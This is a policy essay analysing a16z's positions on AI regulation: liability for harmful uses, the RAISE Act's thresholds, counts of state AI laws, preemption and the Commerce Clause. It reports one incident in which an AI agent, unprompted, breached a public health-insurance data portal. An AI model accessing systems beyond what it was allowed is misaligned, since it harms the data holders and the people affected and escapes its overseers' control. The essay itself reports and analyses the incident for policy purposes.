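A biased hiring tool is harder to deal with. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, but a rejected applicant doesn't see how the decision was made. Perault spent a summer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division as a law student. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he recalls that cases there never arrived with clear facts and lawyers had to build them. He expects AI discrimination cases to be similar, and wants enforcers to have more staff, money and technical training.

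Those enforcers would also need evidence. Even a well-funded office will struggle to prove harm if nobody has to test the hiring tool or record whom it rejects. Requiring employers to test such tools seems to fit Perault's principle, because the rule applies to a particular use of AI. Yet in the ITIF interview he lists impact assessments for important decisions among the burdens he objects to. He seems to object to duties that apply before anyone has proved harm, whether they fall on those who build AI or those who use it.

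### When punishment comes too late

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked Perault about harms too large to punish afterwards. He said a fine would be an inadequate response to a lab leak that had killed ten million people. Perault replied that society did not clamp down on virus research after COVID, probably because the same research helps to stop pandemics. He argued that the law should punish the release of a virus but let researchers keep working. He added that he did not know the rules for biological research. Those rules don't support his argument, because American labs must register with the federal government before they can hold the most dangerous pathogens.

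Suppose a terrorist plans a biological attack with the help of an open model, which anyone can download and run. Prosecutors can charge him if he survives, but the threat of prison may not deter someone who is willing to die. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

a16z's answer depends on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. If textbooks and other models would have helped the terrorist just as much, restricting this one saves nobody. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, points out in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that people can get powerful open models from abroad, including from China, whatever American law says. This is a strong argument against restricting an American model that is no better than the Chinese ones. It is a weak argument against checking a model that is well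 ahead of anything available to download, because then the terrorist has no substitute.

In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues argue for regulating uses until people understand AI's marginal risks better. Much of that understanding can come only from testing the models, ideally before release, and their developers are best placed to run or allow the tests. If governments don't require this testing, they may wait a long time for the evidence.

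Regulating uses helps least when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, does something nobody asked for. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

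If a person had broken in, prosecutors would have asked what that person intended. But when nobody told the agent to break in, there may be no guilty user. a16z proposes that courts presume the user is liable for what an AI produces in response to a prompt, unless the developer is clearly responsible. Its example of developer responsibility is deliberately designing a product to do wrong, which doesn't fit this kind of accident. A negligence claim might still succeed, but the court would then have to examine the agent's development, including how the developer trained, tested and contained it.

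### Startups and New York's RAISE Act

Supporters of development rules often respond to the concern about startups by exempting small companies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how difficult it is to decide which companies are small. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The bill barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*).

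Perault told Labenz that the bill seemed to count training costs cumulatively, so a startup that kept building $25 million models would eventually count as a large developer. Appenzeller calls any fixed limit on computing operations "a time bomb", because a leading chip now does about 1,000 times as many operations per second as one from ten years ago. A startup that builds on someone else's open model may not know how much the original training cost. Perault preferred a revenue threshold, because a company that takes in hundreds of millions of dollars can afford compliance.

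New York ended up close to his position on this point. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature replaced the text with a version centered on disclosure, which she signed in March 2026. The new version defines a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

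From January 2027, large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Every developer above the computing threshold, large or not, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A startup that trains a very large model therefore has some duties even if it has no revenue, so Perault's worry about startups still partly applies. a16z also complains that California's identical revenue threshold could cover a startup that grows very fast, and mentions one that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months. That complaint is unconvincing because a company with that much revenue can hire a compliance team, as Perault's own case for revenue thresholds assumes.

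Perault also doubts that safety plans do much good. He told Labenz that publishing one does not mean a company will have no safety incidents. Labenz largely agreed and said the purpose was to avoid "flying blind". If a published plan does little, that could justify stronger rules, such as outside testing, as easily as no rules. New York's reporting duty also has gaps, since it covers loss of control over a model only when someone dies or is injured, so an incident like the Medicare breach might not qualify.

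### Where a16z accepts rules on development

a16z has itself proposed some rules for developers. In April 2025 it began pitching a fact sheet to policymakers, as Axios (2025) reported. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, proposed that developers of base models, the general models that others build on, should have to publish basic information with each release. This would include the release date, the date when the training data ends, the languages the model supports and where the company is based. Startups that adapt someone else's model would be exempt.

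He kept the list short partly for constitutional reasons. Under the First Amendment, the government can most easily force companies to disclose commercial information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome to produce. A federal appeals court blocked one California law that made companies assess risks to children online and another that made them report on their content moderation. Perault expects laws that force companies to predict AI's dangers to fail in the same way. This worry is reasonable for forecasts but less convincing for a duty to report incidents, since whether an incident happened is much closer to plain fact.

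The sheet would help someone choose a chatbot, but a regulator could not use it to find out whether the model can help make a pathogen. Perault judges disclosures by whether they are useful to consumers. Most safety information looks useless by that standard, because its main readers would be regulators and outside researchers.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* includes a similar fact sheet and goes further. Its first proposal is still to punish harmful uses, with more resources for enforcers and new laws only where evidence shows a marginal risk. For children, though, a16z accepts rules about how companies design their products. Providers would have to bar children under 13 without a parent's consent. When they know a user is a teenager, they would have to offer parental controls and make clear that the user is talking to an AI. They would also need a plan for users who mention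 suicide. All of these duties would apply before any child had come to harm.

a16z suggests that a federal technical office could test AI models for the gravest dangers, which are their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and to evade human control. Because these tests examine the model itself, the firm comes close to accepting that punishing misuse is not enough. It is less careful about hacking. It says AI will let less skilled people attack critical infrastructure, but also that "AI does not create net-new incremental risk" because defenders get the same tools. Even if a bank is safer with those tools, a hospital that has not installed them is in more danger than before.

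a16z does not say whether developers would have to hand over their models for testing, or what the government could do about a model that gave real help with a weapon. If the office could not require access or delay a release, it might learn that an open model was dangerous only after people had downloaded it.

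## Whether Congress or the states should make AI rules

After publishing its 2022 guide for state lawmakers, the UNC center surveyed the technology laws that states passed, and Brennen continued the survey at NYU. Perault still uses the survey's figures but now argues that some of the laws it counts go beyond what a state should do.

### Counting state laws

Brennen and Perault found 65 technology laws in 2023. According to West, Perault and Brennen (2024), in *The state of state tech policy*, 20 of them were AI laws, passed in 15 states. These mostly built capacity or dealt with a specific problem, and did not try to regulate AI comprehensively. The numbers then rose quickly:

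| Year | Technology laws | AI laws | States passing AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| 2024 | 238 | 107 | 41 |
| 2025 | 345 | 159 | 46 |
| 2026, to July 1 | no total yet | 109 | 29 |

The totals exaggerate the growth because the 2023 survey covered six topics and the later ones covered eight. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported a 163% increase for 2024, explaining in a footnote that this compares only the six topics in both surveys. The raw totals would give 266%. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in '24, report finds* (2024) repeated the 163% figure without that explanation.

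The AI figures are easier to compare, but people disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, the NYU center counted 159 AI laws, the tracking firm MultiState counted 136, and Perault has mentioned about 200.

The 2026 figures cover only half a year, and Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Still, 39 states had passed AI laws by the same date in 2025. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, suggests that pressure from Washington may have discouraged some states from passing AI laws. That is plausible, although the lack of sessions in four states explains part of the drop in states, and the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109.

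### Perault's division of labor

*Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) was published in February 2025, three months after Perault joined a16z. It proposed that Congress make any rules about the "design, construction, and performance of AI models". Congress would also decide who is liable for AI content and for infringing intellectual property. States would police harmful uses within their borders and keep enforcing their consumer protection, criminal, civil rights and antitrust laws. They could also run policy experiments such as sandboxes.

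His main reason is that AI products cross state lines. He asks readers to imagine a messaging company that has to offer one version of its app in Florida and another in California. Someone traveling between the two states would find that the app had changed, and the company would spend its time maintaining separate versions instead of improving the product. He also repeats his argument that startups lack the legal staff to keep up with state bills.

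Perault also warns that if American developers spend too much complying with state laws, people will get their AI from China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had just released a model that alarmed Washington, and he presents the release as proof of this danger. It proves that Chinese companies can compete, but it is little evidence about the effect of state laws, because Colorado's AI law had not yet taken effect and California and New York had not yet enacted their laws on the most powerful models.

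The point about startups is more convincing, but it is partly an argument against regulation of any kind. In a later article for a16z, Perault cites a study that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones under Europe's privacy law. That law applies across the European Union, so a single standard can also hurt small companies if it is demanding enough.

### A moratorium, a federal standard and the Constitution

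People often use "preemption" for several different ways of limiting state law. Suppose California requires AI developers to publish a safety plan.

- Under a **moratorium**, California could not enforce the requirement for a fixed number of years. Congress would not have to put anything in its place.
- Under **preemption by a federal standard**, developers would follow a federal rule on safety plans instead of California's.
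- Under the **dormant Commerce Clause**, the requirement would stand unless someone sued and persuaded a judge that it unduly burdened interstate commerce.

A moratorium is legally a kind of preemption, since Congress is telling states what they may not do. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, Perault asked a panel of appellate lawyers whether Congress has to regulate a subject before it can preempt state laws on it. Allon Kedem replied that there must be some federal law, but that it need not match the state laws it displaces. He cited Section 230, which blocks many state tort claims without being a tort law. William Jay added that Congress can forbid states from passing certain laws but cannot order them to pass or enforce any. He also thought a very broad moratorium might face a challenge if it reached matters that states traditionally control, such as medical malpractice.

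In his February 2025 article, Perault discussed a moratorium, an option that a bipartisan House task force had raised. He wrote that it "could have the benefit" of establishing a national approach while AI was young, and that states could regulate again "once an initial learning period is complete." He did not say how long the period should last or ask Congress to pass a particular bill.

Policymakers and researchers were supposed to use the moratorium to gather data on the costs and benefits of AI and of regulating it. But a moratorium would make it much harder to learn about regulation, because no state could try out the rules it blocked. Perault's earlier work on policy experiments points to a better design, in which some states adopt a rule, others don't, and researchers compare the results.

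The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have restricted states more than Perault's division of labor does. It exempted generally applicable laws, so a state could still have prosecuted fraud committed with AI under an ordinary fraud statute. Perault would also let a state pass a fraud law aimed specifically at AI. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, recorded after the White House published a framework in March 2026, Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said the firm's view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium." McCune, its head of government affairs, said in the same conversation that the moratorium had been "the right thing to do" but "completely misunderstood."

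### The dormant Commerce Clause argument

Perault does not think states are free to regulate model development just because Congress has failed to. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, rely mainly on a test from the 1970 Supreme Court case Pike v. Bruce Church. A judge weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and strikes the law down if the burden is "clearly excessive". Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, apply the test like this:

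1. Some state AI bills would make developers across the country carry out tests, audits and risk assessments.
2. This paperwork would do little to make the state's own residents safer.
3. Developers could not avoid the cost by leaving the state, because they cannot control where people use an open model. Many could not pass it on either, because their chatbots are free.
4. The burden may therefore be clearly excessive, which would make such laws unconstitutional.

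The main obstacle is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, a 2023 Supreme Court case. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, including animals raised in other states. The majority upheld the law over the dissent of four justices, who pointed to added costs of at least $290 million. California was in effect regulating how farmers elsewhere made a product if they wanted to sell it there. The Constitution therefore does not draw the general line between making a product and using it that Perault's division of labor draws.

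Perault and Ramaswamy point out that six of the nine justices in this ruling wanted to keep the Pike test. They also argue that AI developers have fewer choices than farmers, because a farmer could raise separate herds for California or stop selling there, while a developer who puts an open model online can't limit one version to California or keep the model out of the state.

This distinction works well for open models but much less well for a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers, because the company can turn away customers in a particular state. Perault himself predicted in 2023 that chatbot makers might withdraw from some states to avoid lawsuits.

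Perault and Ramaswamy also warn that a developer in Washington State who never does business in California could be liable under a California bill, because nothing in the bill limits where it applies. That seems unlikely, since courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. Two of their other examples are out of date. New York has replaced the version of the RAISE Act that they feared could block a model's release, and Colorado has greatly narrowed its law.

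The claim about small local benefits is hard to test. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a state law's costs and benefits properly. They are probably right, but the lack of data weakens their constitutional argument. A company that challenges a law has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, so missing data usually helps the state. Perault accepts that better evidence would lead courts to uphold some laws as well as strike down others.

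### How much of a patchwork there is

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, complained of "fifty states" going in "fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. But Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025. Using MultiState's analysis, he says 81% of the enacted laws put no mandates on private AI companies.

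Hayden also examined 276 AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. Another 43 were budget laws, one of which paid for using AI to control invasive species.

These figures rebut the argument based on the 1,200 bills, but not Perault's own. He said that "even a handful of states" could cause trouble if they took different approaches to AI models, and 12 states is more than that. A count of laws can't show whether a company faces duties that differ or conflict, which is what matters here.

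So far, the duties that states impose overlap a good deal. Brennen found that most of the 14 companion chatbot laws passed in the first half of 2026 built on the laws California and New York had passed the year before. They differed mainly on age checks and parental oversight. New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's law, though Illinois legislators have passed a bill that also requires yearly outside audits. Perault and Ramaswamy describe duties in California, New York and Colorado that would be expensive, but they do not identify any two that a company could not obey together.

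A company can often comply by following the strictest state's law. This is still expensive, and it lets one state set the rule for everyone, which Perault objects to. The overlap between state laws may not last either. In 2024 the NYU center saw a national standard emerging in state privacy law. A year later, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues described it as "increasingly fragmented" in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*.

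A bigger problem is that Perault's plan would leave most of the patchwork in place. He says a16z once warned a company in its portfolio about a state bill that the company had not heard of and that would have essentially put it out of business. Under his plan, that company would still need to track bills in fifty legislatures on fraud, hiring, insurance and children's safety. His hypothetical messaging company might still have to offer two versions of its app if Florida required age checks and California did not.

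### The states' case and a16z's reply

State officials say they are acting because Congress has not. Perault and Ramaswamy's own figures show that Congress passed no laws governing AI in 2024, while the states passed more than 100. Officials from both parties make this complaint. According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's most prestigious VC pitches AI regulatory ideas to Congress*, nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter, written by a Republican representative from South Carolina, opposing curbs on state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his own proposals to protect consumers, "We have a right to do this."

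a16z replies in its roadmap for federal legislation that states would keep a large role. They could enforce their own laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, their courts could still hear tort claims, and they might take the lead on insurance and education. Perault adds that the principle should appeal to both parties, since Democrats who like California's rules would be alarmed if Texas set a national standard.

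This is a good answer to DeSantis, but not to a state that wants to regulate the most powerful models because it thinks punishing dangerous uses afterwards may be too late. If Congress replaced the California and New York laws with only the fact sheet a16z prefers, developers would no longer have to publish safety plans.

The line between development and use is also unclear. A state might require chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with teenagers. That is a child safety rule, which a16z would leave to the states, but complying may require a developer to change how it trains the model.

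McCune says a16z only wants what other industries have, and asks whether anyone would abolish the Securities and Exchange Commission and let California regulate finance for the whole country. But federal financial regulators have far more power than a16z wants anyone to have over AI. A new bank, for example, needs the government's permission to open. Perault objects to any rule that would require a model to reach a set score on a government test before its release, because he regards that as licensing.

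### What happened in Washington

The 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years. Hung (2026) recounts in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that it was Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, and that the Senate removed it on July 1, 2025. In November, President Trump called for a single federal standard. Republicans in Congress then tried, according to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed.

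In December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile survey of the firm's investments, Johnston (2026) says the firm successfully pushed for the order.

An executive order does not displace state law by itself, because preemption needs a basis in federal law. The privacy group EPIC was still making this point a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order may still have influenced states. It said the federal government should not preempt state laws on child safety or data centers, and Brennen found that legislatures moved toward both subjects in 2026. But he found no simple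 link between a state's decision to pass AI laws and its ruling party or the broadband money it stood to lose.

The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to respect states' traditional police powers and local zoning. Perault welcomed the framework because he thought it targeted state rules on AI development more than rules on harmful use.

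A bipartisan draft in June came closer to Perault's position than any earlier proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft would not preempt state laws on AI use. It would preempt California's training-data disclosure law and move regulation of the most powerful models to the federal level, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

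In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for such models so far, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good. The preemption would last three years rather than ten, and this time developers would have federal duties while it was in force. But a weak federal rule could still protect people less than the state laws it replaced.

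*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. The bill would have given a16z preemption but also created the kind of federal power over releases that Perault rejects. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

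Democrats then won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trump can still veto their bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes that this split will lead to light regulation, because many members want strict rules and the administration does not. Congress and Trump could just as easily fail to agree on any law, and the state laws would then stay in force unless courts struck them down.

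Perault does not appear to have commented publicly on the Senate bill or the election. Preemption will now need Democratic votes, and Democrats are likely to ask for stronger duties on developers in return. a16z may therefore have to choose between a stricter federal standard than it wants and the state laws it has opposed for two years.
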